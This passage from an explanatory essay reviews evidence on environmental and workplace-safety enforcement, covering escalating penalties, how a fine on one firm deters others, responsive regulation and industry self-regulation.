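This pattern fits the expected-penalty account better than the alternatives. Auditors also gave plants advice on pollution control, but if that advice had caused the improvement, moderately dirty plants should have improved too. Public shame is an unlikely explanation because the reports went to the plant and the board. Still, the dirtiest plants also had the most room to improve, and the estimates for plants at each level of pollution are imprecise. As in Norway, the researchers did not vary the penalties, so they inferred their role.

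The threat was also partly hypothetical. The board had mostly ignored audit reports because it didn't trust them, and an industry group had sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up. Plants seem to have reacted to what the board might do with reliable reports. The threat didn't work on every plant, since around 30 percent filed no audit in a given year even though the penalty for this was closure.

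Random visits failed to find more extreme polluters, which Duflo and colleagues at first took as a sign that the board already knew most of them. In the published version they call the board's information poor, and the audit results support that. If the board had known exactly who the worst polluters were, it would have learned little from honest audits, and those plants would have had less reason to change. But plants that received both extra inspections and honest audits did not improve more than plants that received only one. The economists find this puzzling, and suggest that the audits may have added little to what inspections had already uncovered.

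### How a small fine can have a large effect

Gujarat's board had harsh penalties and used them on a few plants. American regulators of the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, inspected most polluters infrequently and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time (Harrington 1988, *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*). Economists call this the Harrington paradox. Nyborg and Telle mostly explained it away in Norway by separating minor violations from serious ones.

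Harrington's own answer was escalation, in which a regulator treats a firm more harshly because of its past violations. The regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with many inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating moves to the strict group and can leave only by complying. Getting caught therefore leads to years of harsher treatment as well as the fine.

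In an invented example, complying costs a firm $50,000 a year. In the ordinary group, a violator has a 20 percent chance of getting caught in any year and pays a $20,000 fine if caught, so its expected penalty is $4,000 a year. If this is the only group, the firm violates every year. To make the firm comply through the fine alone, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $250,000.

A regulator could add a strict group in which inspectors visit every firm each year and always catch violations, and the fine is $40,000. A firm returns to the ordinary group after five clean years. Even the strict fine is lower than the cost of complying, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would still violate. But a firm that never complied would pay $40,000 every year once it was in the strict group. A firm does better to violate until it gets caught, which takes five years on average, and then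 comply for five years to return to the ordinary group. Over that ten-year cycle it pays one $20,000 fine and $250,000 in compliance costs, or $27,000 a year.

Finally, suppose that being in the strict group itself costs the firm $50,000 a year in extra paperwork, delayed permits and managers' time. The ten-year cycle would then cost $52,000 a year, and the firm would save money by complying from the start.

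| System | Firm's cheapest policy | Average cost to the firm per year | Share of years in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 fine only | Always violate | $4,000 | None |
| Fine plus strict group | Violate until caught, then comply until released | $27,000 | Half |
| Fine plus a strict group that is costly to be in | Always comply | $50,000 | All |

In the last row the regulator collects no fines at all. Someone looking at its records would see few inspections, no penalties and full compliance, and might conclude that the penalties were unnecessary. (The example ignores interest. A firm that cares little about future costs would be harder to move.)

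Escalating penalties also requires the regulator to keep track of past violations and act on them. In Gujarat, a plant that the board had warned usually heard nothing more. Some American rules take past violations into account automatically. In California, a water polluter faces a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious violation, while lesser violations trigger the minimum only when there are four or more in six months.

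### Estimates from the US Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act has something close to Harrington's strict group. Regulators can label a repeat offender a "high priority violator", which brings more frequent inspections and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of this escalation, using a model in which a plant decides when to invest in cleaner technology, knowing that further violations will worsen its standing with the regulator. They found that the label itself is a burden for most plants, in addition to any fines. The last row of the table assumes such a burden.

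They then simulated a regulator that ignored a plant's history. If it imposed the same total fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To hold damage constant, it would have to raise fines by 519 percent. Considering history works better because the regulator can spare plants that fix their problems early and keep its heaviest penalties for those that don't. Plants therefore invest to stay off the list.

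These figures come from a model, since no regulator abolished escalation and measured what happened. They depend on plants looking ahead roughly as the model assumes. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because it follows from the same logic as the simple example.

### The case for punishing occasional violators

Regulators can go too far in escalating penalties for repeat violators. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied industrial plants under the US Clean Water Act, where regulators punish frequent violators far more severely for the same violation. They estimated that one more sanction would deter ten times as many violations if regulators imposed it on an infrequent violator rather than a frequent one.

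Their argument starts from the fact that punishment is expensive for the regulator too. It has to pay staff and lawyers, negotiate, handle appeals and put up with political pressure. Suppose a plant commits *V* violations a year and expects an average penalty of *P* for each. If every dollar of penalty costs the regulator *c*, then maintaining the threat costs

*c* × *P* × *V*

a year. A plant that violates every month has a *V* of 12, and one that violates once a decade has a *V* of 0.1. At the same expected penalty, the threat against the first plant costs 120 times as much, because the regulator keeps having to carry it out. The threat against the second is nearly free.

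Frequent violators responded more, in absolute terms, to an increase in the expected penalty, so a regulator that looked only at responsiveness would punish them even more. But Shimshack and Ward found that the cost of penalising them so often far outweighed the benefit of their stronger response.

This need not contradict the Clean Air Act result. Blundell and colleagues consider removing escalation altogether, while Shimshack and Ward consider where the next sanction should go in a system that already has a great deal of escalation. Regulators could gain from having a group of firms they treat more strictly and still be spending too much on that group.

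A deeper difference is that Shimshack and Ward treat each plant as permanently either an occasional or a frequent violator. In Harrington's account, an occasional violator behaves well partly because it fears the regulator will class it as a frequent one. Cutting penalties for frequent violators would weaken that fear, an effect that a model with fixed types leaves out. Shimshack and Ward also count violations, which the law tells the agencies to minimise, and treat them all alike. In Gujarat, a plant at ten times the limit and one at 1.1 times would each count as one violation, though the first does far more harm. A regulator that cares about total pollution would have a stronger reason to pursue the worst offenders.

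### How much freedom should regulators have?

Regulators need judgement to aim penalties, but they can also use it to hide favouritism. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, looked for favouritism in every recorded water-quality violation in California from 2000 to 2014, concentrating on wastewater treatment plants. Regulators often imposed different penalties for similar violations. Kang and Silveira estimate that most of this variation reflected differences in what compliance would cost each plant, and that giving every regulator the same priorities would have reduced the variation by only 11 percent.

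They also simulated applying the same penalty schedule to all plants. Violations would fall by about 6 percent on average, but total penalties would rise, and plants that posed a high threat to water quality would commit more violations. In another simulation, regulators could charge only a fixed penalty per violation, however many a plant committed. Keeping compliance at its existing level would then require 10 percent more in penalties. This is far smaller than the Clean Air Act estimate, but the industries differ, and the California simulation removed only one part of regulators' discretion.

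How well discretion works depends on the regulator using it. In a further simulation, a regulator that put a very high value on clean water and regarded enforcement as almost costless would halve the number of violations, while imposing 77 percent more in penalties. Kang and Silveira treat that reduction as an upper limit on the violations that lax or corrupt regulators might be allowing. The Gujarat results call for similar caution, because the finding that the board chose its targets well covers only one agency and compares its choices with random selection, which is a weak benchmark.

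### Checks that firms can see coming

The timing of monitoring matters as well. Many US air-quality monitors have measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air near these monitors was dirtier on days when they were off. The gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaching federal standards, and local governments issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

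These monitors measure the air over an area, so the study does not show which firms were responsible or whether any broke a permit. It does show that a predictable check can improve measured air quality more than actual air quality. This is also a reason for caution about the Harrington paradox, because some of the compliance that puzzled economists may have existed mainly when someone was measuring. Most compliance records also depend on what polluters report. In California, plants themselves reported 95 percent of recorded water violations.

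The penalties behind the US air standards may even have contributed to the problem, since an area with more to lose from a bad reading has more reason to arrange a good one. Unannounced checks make good readings harder to arrange. In Gujarat, plants knew when an auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for that day, but the engineers who later checked the auditor's work came without warning.

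## Does punishing one firm change the others?

In Gray and Scholz's study, OSHA's fines did little to reduce injuries overall because most plants never received one. Enforcement would achieve far more if each fine also changed how other firms that heard about it behaved, an effect called general deterrence. Evidence of this effect also avoids a problem in the OSHA studies, where fines and serious findings nearly always came together. No inspector has told the neighbours of a fined plant what to fix, so an inspector's findings can't explain any improvement there.

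### A fine at one paper mill

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids every month. Exceeding a permit was a violation whether or not an inspector had visited, so the count of violations did not depend on where inspectors went.

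Twenty-three regulators, mostly state agencies, oversaw the mills. The mills had 423 violations but received only 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000, but a single fine of $600,000 made up more than half the total. The other 23 averaged about $24,000.

A regulator's reputation exists in the minds of mill managers, where nobody can measure it directly. Shimshack and Ward used a simple stand-in. Let *R* be 1 if the regulator fined any mill in its jurisdiction during the previous 12 months, and 0 if it didn't. Let *O* be 1 if it fined this particular mill. They then estimated each mill's tendency to violate, *y*, in a given month:

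*y* = −0.51*R* − 0.07*O* + other influences

The mill violates if *y* is above zero. *R* applies to every mill in the jurisdiction, including the fined one, so the 0.07 measures only the fined mill's extra response. That estimate could easily be due to chance, but the 0.51 is unlikely to be. The other influences include inspections, the season, the mill's size and its past emissions. The model also allows for some mills being persistently worse than others, so the estimates come from changes over time.

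Because these units have no direct meaning, Shimshack and Ward compared the state's predicted violation rate after each fine with the predicted rate had there been no fine. The response common to all mills cut the rate by 64 percent on average over the following year, with a range from 31 to 75 percent. Adding the fined mill's extra response brought the average reduction to 67 percent. By the second year, the common response had shrunk to about 27 percent, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

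The size of a fine mattered less than whether the regulator imposed one. A fine 10 percent larger was associated with only about 1 percent fewer violations. This fits the idea that mills were mainly learning whether their regulator was willing to fine anyone.

### How many violations does a fine prevent?

When violations are rare, a two-thirds reduction can prevent only a few of them. The mills committed 423 violations in nine years, or about 0.22 per mill per year, so a state with 20 such mills would average about 4.3 a year.

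| | Violations expected without a fine | Reduction after one fine | Violations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.3 | 67% | 2.9 |
| Second year | 4.3 | 27% | 1.2 |

One fine therefore prevents about four violations over two years, if the uncertain second-year estimate is right. If the fined mill was typical, it would account for about 0.15 of the 2.9 violations avoided in the first year, so a study of that mill alone would miss nearly all of the benefit.

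The number of violations a fine prevents depends on how many firms are in the jurisdiction. The average jurisdiction in the sample had only nine mills, so a fine there would prevent about 1.4 violations in the first year. The two-thirds reduction can't be applied again to a second fine in the same year, because *R* is already 1 after the first and the model can't show what a second one adds. Regulators in the sample were far from issuing two fines a year, since they averaged one every nine years.

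### Orders without money attached

Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out a first-year effect on the state's mills even a tenth as large as a fine's.

A formal notice of non-compliance is close to a finding with no penalty attached. In theory it should still have some effect, because it puts a violation on the mill's record and may lead to a fine. But fines were so rare that mills had little reason to expect one to follow.

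Inspections did somewhat better. An extra inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill over the next year, though this effect had mostly gone by the second year. On the model's scale, it was roughly a third as large as the effect of a fine, whereas a fine reduced violations at every mill in the jurisdiction. Shimshack and Ward suggest that inspectors notice maintenance problems that are easy to correct, which is a modest version of the explanation that inspections work by teaching firms.

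### Could something else explain the two thirds?

The estimate is based on 24 fines from eight regulators, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect it. It also relies on mills' own reports, and after a neighbour is fined, a mill has more reason both to avoid violations and to hide them. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, even in the year after a fine. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit. The stronger reason to think the reports were honest is that employees who falsified them risked jail.

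Fines also tend to follow bad periods, which usually end anyway, so the mills' records could improve after a fine even if it had no effect. This is less of a problem here because the model compares the year after a fine with the mills' usual record, not just with the bad months before it.

A harder objection is that a fine may be one sign of a general crackdown. A new governor might appoint a stricter agency head, who fines one mill and also calls the others. Violations would fall across the state even if no manager heard about the fine. The mills would still be responding to a more credible threat, but regulators who copied only the fine would not see the same drop in violations.

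### Why mills already in compliance cut their pollution

Fining one mill can lead others to cut their discharges, even if they already comply with their permits. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) studied 251 mills in 28 states, with data up to 2004. The typical mill discharged well under half of what its permit allowed, and only about 1 percent of mills were in violation in an average month. In the year after a fine, total discharges in the state fell by about 7 percent, and most of that drop came from mills that were already complying. If firms obeyed the law only to avoid penalties, those well within their permits should have ignored a fine on a neighbour.

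Mills across the whole range responded, from the cleanest quarter to the dirtiest tenth, and dirtier mills tended to respond more. Even a mill at the 90th percentile discharged only 75 percent of its limit for oxygen-depleting waste and 62 percent of its limit for solids.

Part of the explanation is that mills don't fully control their discharges. Many treat their wastewater with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions, and the treatment basins are often outdoors. So a mill that is normally far below its limit can exceed it in a bad month. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit.

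Mills therefore aim low to leave a margin for accidents. Let *z* be the level a mill aims for, and let *F*(*z*) be the fine it would expect, given its random ups and downs, if the regulator punished every violation. Let *P* be the share of violations that the mill thinks will actually lead to a fine. Aiming slightly lower then saves the mill

*P* × *F*′(*z*)

where *F*′(*z*) is how much the expected fine changes with a small change in the target. Even for a mill well below its limit, *F*′(*z*) is above zero as long as accidents are possible. A fine on a neighbour raises *P*, and a lower target becomes worth paying for.

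Suppose a mill now exceeds its limit in one month out of 50, and could halve that risk with better maintenance. It would avoid 0.12 violations a year. If the fine is $50,000 and the mill thinks that one violation in 20 leads to a fine, the maintenance saves it $300 a year. If a neighbour's fine persuades it that the chance is one in two, the saving rises to $3,000. (These numbers are invented.)

Shimshack and Ward tested this by estimating how erratic each mill's discharges were. After a fine, mills at greater risk of accidentally exceeding their limit for oxygen-depleting waste made larger cuts in that waste. These mills also made larger cuts in solids, whereas a mill's risk of violating its solids limit did not predict its response. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill that improves it to avoid one kind of violation also reduces the other pollutant.

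This is good evidence that the mills were responding to the threat of a fine, since general goodwill would not obviously produce the same pattern. It also means a count of violations understates a fine's effect.

### Naming violators in the press

Paper mills in one state can presumably learn about each other's fines through the industry. OSHA deliberately publicized its own penalties. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) gives an example from Georgia, where the regional office already had such a rule. OSHA issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville on April 16, 2009, and the local newspaper reported it the same day.

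The threshold created something close to an experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but was far more likely to be the subject of a press release. OSHA never announced the rule, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below the threshold. Any difference between the neighbours of these two workplaces is therefore probably due to the publicity.

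After a press release, facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73 percent. Serious accidents also became less common at these facilities, so employers were not just preparing for inspections. By comparison, an inspection reduces violations at later inspections of the same workplace by between 28 and 48 percent.

Johnson (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The paper's 2017 draft estimated "at least 40". The published figure is probably higher because it covers a wider area. Johnson's 2022 slides show that peers up to 50 kilometres away improved about 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The exact number of inspections depends on which neighbours are counted, but even 40 would be a large effect for one press release.

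The press releases had a visible effect on employers only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not the employers' own workers belonged to one. Johnson's explanation is that workers use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers improve in advance to avoid those demands. If the releases had worked mainly by showing that OSHA was willing to impose fines, employers in areas with weak unions should have improved too, since they faced the same regulator.

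So publicity can act as a sanction in its own right if someone is in a position to use it. It's less clear that a published finding would work without a fine. Penalties just above and just below the threshold were nearly equal, so the difference in behaviour came from the publicity. But all these press releases described violations serious enough for a penalty of about $40,000 or more, and nobody tested a press release about a violation that OSHA had decided not to punish.

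### Letters that spread through networks

Two experiments in tax and fee collection assigned enforcement at random, so they give firmer evidence that its effects spread beyond the people targeted. Neither imposed a punishment. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2019) reports on an Austrian experiment that varied the content of letters to households suspected of evading the television licence fee. The data covered neighbourhood networks of more than 500,000 households. Households outside the experiment became more likely to start paying when their neighbours received letters. The total effect on these households was about as large as the direct effect on the recipients.

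In the published version, Drago and colleagues (2020) found that the effect was concentrated among close neighbours. It was stronger when the recipient was well placed in the local network to pass information on, and weaker when many households in one place received the same treatment. An agency with a limited number of letters would therefore do better to spread them across different places.

The second experiment involved firms in Uganda, where both the seller and the buyer report a sale for value-added tax, and the tax authority can see when their figures disagree. Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, sent enforcement letters about such discrepancies to the seller, the buyer or both, chosen at random. Firms corrected 23.8 percent of the discrepancies covered by a letter, fourteen times the rate in the control group. Sellers made most of the corrections,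 even when only the buyer had received a letter, so the buyers must have told them.

Letters to Norwegian importers and Gujarati factories had no detectable effect even on the firms that received them. The most likely reason for the difference is that these letters announced more audits or repeated the pollution limits, whereas the Ugandan letters pointed to a particular mismatch that the authority had already found. A firm that learns the authority knows about a particular transaction has good reason to call its trading partner.

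### When the effect leaks away or fails to appear

Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2018), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied US manufacturers under the Clean Water Act and found that a fine reduced pollution at other plants under the same regulator but raised it at plants in the same industry under a different regulator. Increases in nearby states offset about half of the reduction in the state that issued the fine.

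They attribute this to competition. When one state's regulator gets tougher, its plants spend more on pollution control or produce less. Rivals across the state border can then sell more, and they pollute more as a result. In a summary for the Darden School of Business, Shimshack compares this to squeezing a balloon. If a fine prevents 100 tonnes of waste in one state, the net reduction is closer to 50 tonnes. This is consistent with the two-thirds result, which concerns violations within a state, but it makes that result a poor guide to what a fine achieves nationally.

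The evidence outside water pollution is less settled. Tompa and colleagues reviewed workplace safety research and found only mixed evidence for general deterrence. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, report that pollution studies consistently find substantial general deterrence. But Shimshack is also an author of the most important of those studies, and much of this research covers the same few American programmes.

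The effect of enforcement may also depend on who owns a facility. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* reports a study by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 728 privately owned and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six US states. Enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act reduced later violations at the government-owned facilities, such as municipal treatment works and public hospitals, but had no significant effect at the private ones.

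Spillovers could help to explain this result, which concerns specific deterrence. It seems to count against the whole theory, because private firms should care most about money. But if a fine improves every private plant in a state by about the same amount, as Shimshack and Ward found for paper mills, a study that looks for extra improvement at the fined plant will find little or nothing. Alternatively, the penalties may have been too small for private firms to notice. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications.

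### What spillover depends on

A penalty can change other firms' behaviour only if they hear about it. Johnson found larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers, which were more likely than national ones to cover OSHA's press releases. The 2017 draft also cites a survey of 233 manufacturers by Thornton and colleagues, in which firms that could recall more penalties at other companies were more likely to have improved their own environmental performance. Hearing about the penalties may have motivated these firms, or firms that care about the environment may pay more attention to such news.

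Other firms also have to keep hearing about punishment for the effect to last. The effect on paper mills had more than halved by the second year. *Joining Forces*, a study of US pollution enforcement and socially responsible investors, similarly found that plants near a punished one cut their emissions but increased them again in the long run. The exceptions were plants near socially responsible mutual funds, which could threaten to sell their shares.

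Sharing a regulator matters because a fine is mainly information about the agency that imposed it. In 2015, according to Shimshack's summary, Texas regulators took about 0.5 enforcement actions per major water polluter and New York regulators took about 0.1, so managers of a New York plant would have been right to give a fine in Texas less weight than one in New York when judging their own risk.

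Regulators can deliberately link enforcement across plants. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) describes rules in Texas under which a violation at one plant can bring tougher enforcement at other plants with the same owner. The owner then has a reason to fix problems at all of its plants, even if managers at the others never hear about the violation.

Finally, a firm has to believe that the same thing could happen to it. Johnson measured the effect of press releases on facilities in the same sector, and Shimshack and Ward studied a single industry in which every large mill had similar permits and waste. Both settings make that belief easier to hold. A company that considers the punished firm smaller, more careless or less well connected can dismiss the penalty as irrelevant to itself, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

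## Can cooperation and self-regulation replace punishment?

When regulators fined one paper mill, other mills in the state cut their pollution, presumably because their managers feared the same treatment. But many firms obey rules when they have almost nothing to fear. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, spent years observing inspectors and managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes nursing home inspections in a jurisdiction that never prosecuted anyone. Homes run for profit often agreed to expensive improvements anyway. Their managers said they did so because the law required it, or because they agreed with the inspector about what was best for the residents.

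### Why punishment might be the wrong tool

The simple deterrence formula predicts that those homes would have done nothing, because their expected penalty was near zero. Ayres and Braithwaite think the formula leaves out part of what managers want. Some owners set a minimum standard of care and then made as much money as they could. Others, often churches and charities, gave the best care they could afford. Tying up residents who might fall or disturb others saves on staff. In 1986, homes in Nevada restrained 77 percent of their residents, while some homes in Australia and the United States refused to restrain anyone.

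Punishment may do harm when managers already want to do the right thing. An administrator complained that one agency's nurses "always assume the worst". People who feel insulted may stop policing themselves, and firms in the same industry teach each other how to fight the regulator. Firms also look for loopholes. The regulator then writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking whatever is easiest to see.

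A threatening inspector also learns less than a friendly one. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors take a friendly inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office wouldn't pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed. This is a good argument for friendliness, but the tactic works only if head office has some reason to do what the inspector says.

The fieldwork shows that some firms have a sense of duty, but not how common such firms are. Nursing homes are also a favourable setting, because staff have daily contact with the people they would be harming. Ayres and Braithwaite expect firms that care mainly about money to exploit a regulator that only persuades, so they do not conclude that persuasion is enough.

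### A pyramid with a severe sanction at the top

Their solution is responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and gets tougher only if the firm refuses to cooperate. In their main example, persuasion is followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. A firm that starts to comply gets gentler treatment again.

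The regulator doesn't need to know in advance what motivates a firm, because a responsible firm has nothing to resent and one that cares only about money finds that holding out gets more and more expensive. Chester Bowles estimated from his work in US price control during the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is one official's impression, but if it is roughly right, most voluntary compliance depends on a credible threat of penalties for other firms.

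Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can rarely use it, and the station knows that. Gujarat's pollution board similarly had few options between a letter and a closure order. Intermediate sanctions also discourage stalling. Even when complying is cheap, a firm can gain by negotiating because every month of talks postpones the expense, but escalation penalises the delay.

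Ayres and Braithwaite call their ideal regulator a "benign big gun". Earlier research on 96 Australian agencies had found a group that fitted this description. These agencies had powers such as taking over a bank or shutting down a broadcaster, but hardly ever used them. The research could not show whether they achieved better compliance than other agencies. A regulator may never use its powers because firms always give way, or because it is too close to the industry to act.

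Later work on the theory also assumes that sanctions remain available. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a legitimate tax authority seldom needs to use coercion because taxpayers know it could. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, John Braithwaite said that the frequency of criminal prosecutions appears to be a weak predictor of compliance, but that prosecutions make a critical contribution when they support the gentler steps below them. He also accepts limits on the theory in *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory*, where he argues from research on civil resistance that violence at the top of a pyramid can backfire, though that has little bearing on fines or licences.

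### What advice achieves

In the 1990s, many US states adopted the cooperative approach, cutting inspections and fines and offering more "compliance assistance", such as workshops, plain-English guides and advisory visits. Rechtschaffen (2000) gathered the available evidence in *Competing Visions*, and some of it was encouraging. In Santa Rosa, California, almost no car repair shops complied with the rules until local regulators replaced their usual enforcement with intensive advice. After two inspections, nearly three-quarters did. In North Carolina, 94 percent of hazardous-waste facilities that had attended a workshop or received other help complied, compared with 75 percent of the rest. Maine reported no improvement from its programme.

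These results are hard to interpret. The Santa Rosa regulators also gave complying shops a sticker and tried to make customers aware of the scheme, so the shops had a commercial reason to improve. Firms that attend a workshop probably care more about the rules to begin with. This selection problem is even bigger in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, which exempts some employers from routine inspections. Injury rates at participating sites in 1992 were 35 to 65 percent below the average expected for their industries, but OSHA admitted only employers with outstanding safety records.

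A Californian experiment from the early 1980s is more persuasive. The state's safety agency stopped routine inspections at some large construction sites and let joint committees of workers and managers police them, with an official assigned to help. Accident rates were significantly lower than at comparable projects, including others run by the same companies. Workers on the committees could see hazards every day, which an occasional inspector can't. But the companies may have offered their best-run sites for the pilot, and the agency could presumably have resumed routine inspections if accidents had risen.

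Rechtschaffen argues that cooperation fails without deterrence. Some of his best evidence is Kathryn Harrison's comparison of pulp and paper mills in the United States and Canada. The two countries had similar rules, but Canadian regulators relied more on cooperation.

| Pollutant | Canadian mills in compliance | US mills in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-depleting waste | 69% | 86–98% |
| Suspended solids | 59% | 92% |

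Two countries can differ in many other ways, and Harrison called the result only prima facie evidence. A case from Alameda County, California, shows more directly what firms did when nobody forced them to act. Between 1985 and 1990, the county had more than 1,000 leaks from underground fuel tanks, and the local agency took no enforcement action at 834 of the sites. Four to nine years after the leak, the owners of 726 of those 834 sites (87 percent) had done nothing to clean up. Cleaning up a fuel leak is expensive, so the deterrence formula predicts that persuasion will fail in cases like this.

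A study of building sites in North Carolina by Raymond Burby and Robert Paterson suggests that advice and enforcement may suit different tasks. More frequent and longer inspections did the most to make developers install and maintain the erosion controls in their plans, which was the expensive part of complying. A cooperative approach worked better for getting them to keep all sediment on the site.

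Rechtschaffen concedes that states that stopped punishing violators often offered little help instead. This is an important weakness in the case against cooperation, because some of the failures he describes show only that lax enforcement fails. Few researchers had compared cooperation and punishment directly. Gray and Shimshack were still recommending that comparison for future research in 2011, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. Rechtschaffen himself proposed more compliance assistance within a system that still punished violators, which is close to the pyramid.

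### An industry that policed itself

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without that backing. Public opinion had turned against the industry, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

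The members did face pressure from each other. Executives met regularly, and a company that lagged could expect some embarrassment. But each company had a reason to let the others do the work, since a better industry reputation would benefit all of them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 US chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in Responsible Care grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities. For each facility they added up the reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals:

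*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

where *e* is the pounds emitted of a chemical and *w* is its toxicity weight. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action under US law, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how much each firm improved from year to year.

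In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The programme probably didn't make its members worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported a large improvement that membership did not cause.

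Firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector were also more likely to be members. They may have joined because a good reputation would protect them, or they may simply have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

This counts against the idea that shared norms and embarrassment among peers are enough. It doesn't prove that the lack of sanctions was to blame, because Responsible Care also lacked independent checks and let firms set their own targets. An executive can't easily embarrass a rival without reliable figures. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had a powerful government regulator behind it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute is widely credited with making plants safer, but it covered far fewer firms, and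 those firms competed less with each other.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Governments can also invite individual firms to police themselves. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Those with a systematic audit programme avoid the punitive part of the penalty altogether, but may still have to pay back what they saved by breaking the rules. By October 1999, 670 companies had used the policy.

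Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record.

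Close surveillance and an explicit threat have opposite effects, even though both put pressure on a plant. One explanation is that a threat changes which plants sign up. A plant that volunteers probably intends to do the work, while one that signs up after a warning may only want the regulator to go away. A threat may also make managers see the work as a concession rather than something they wanted to do. Surveillance has neither problem, because it applies whether or not a plant has promised anything. It also makes a broken promise easier to discover.

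Threats could still be useful even if they produce weaker promises. Suppose 20 plants volunteer to police themselves and 16 of them do it. The regulator then threatens the others, 40 more sign up, and 16 of those follow through. Only 40 percent of the promises made under threat are kept, compared with 80 percent of the voluntary ones, but twice as many plants now police themselves. (These numbers are invented.)

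The result is also not evidence that monitoring works without penalties, because these inspectors, like OSHA's, came from agencies that could punish what they found. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

### No penalty this time, or no penalty possible

In New Jersey, a firm with a minor environmental violation pays nothing if it fixes the problem within 30 to 90 days, but it can expect a penalty if it misses the deadline. This gives it a financial reason to act on the finding. A chemical company that fell behind on its trade association's Responsible Care programme had no such reason, because it could not realistically expect the association to penalise it, then or later.

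If no penalty is possible, extra inspections can't raise the expected penalty above zero. Their findings can still change a firm's conduct by teaching managers something, appealing to their sense of duty, or reaching outsiders with power over the firm, such as customers. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that customer monitoring influenced how closely certified Chinese firms followed their standards.

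Most of the evidence for gentle enforcement comes from firms that were not penalised but still could have been. Norwegian importers that received a warning still had a deadline to meet, and the Californian firms in the random-inspection study dealt with inspectors who could fine them. There is much less evidence from firms that faced no realistic penalty, and it conflicts. Nursing homes made costly improvements, while Responsible Care's members improved no faster than non-members.

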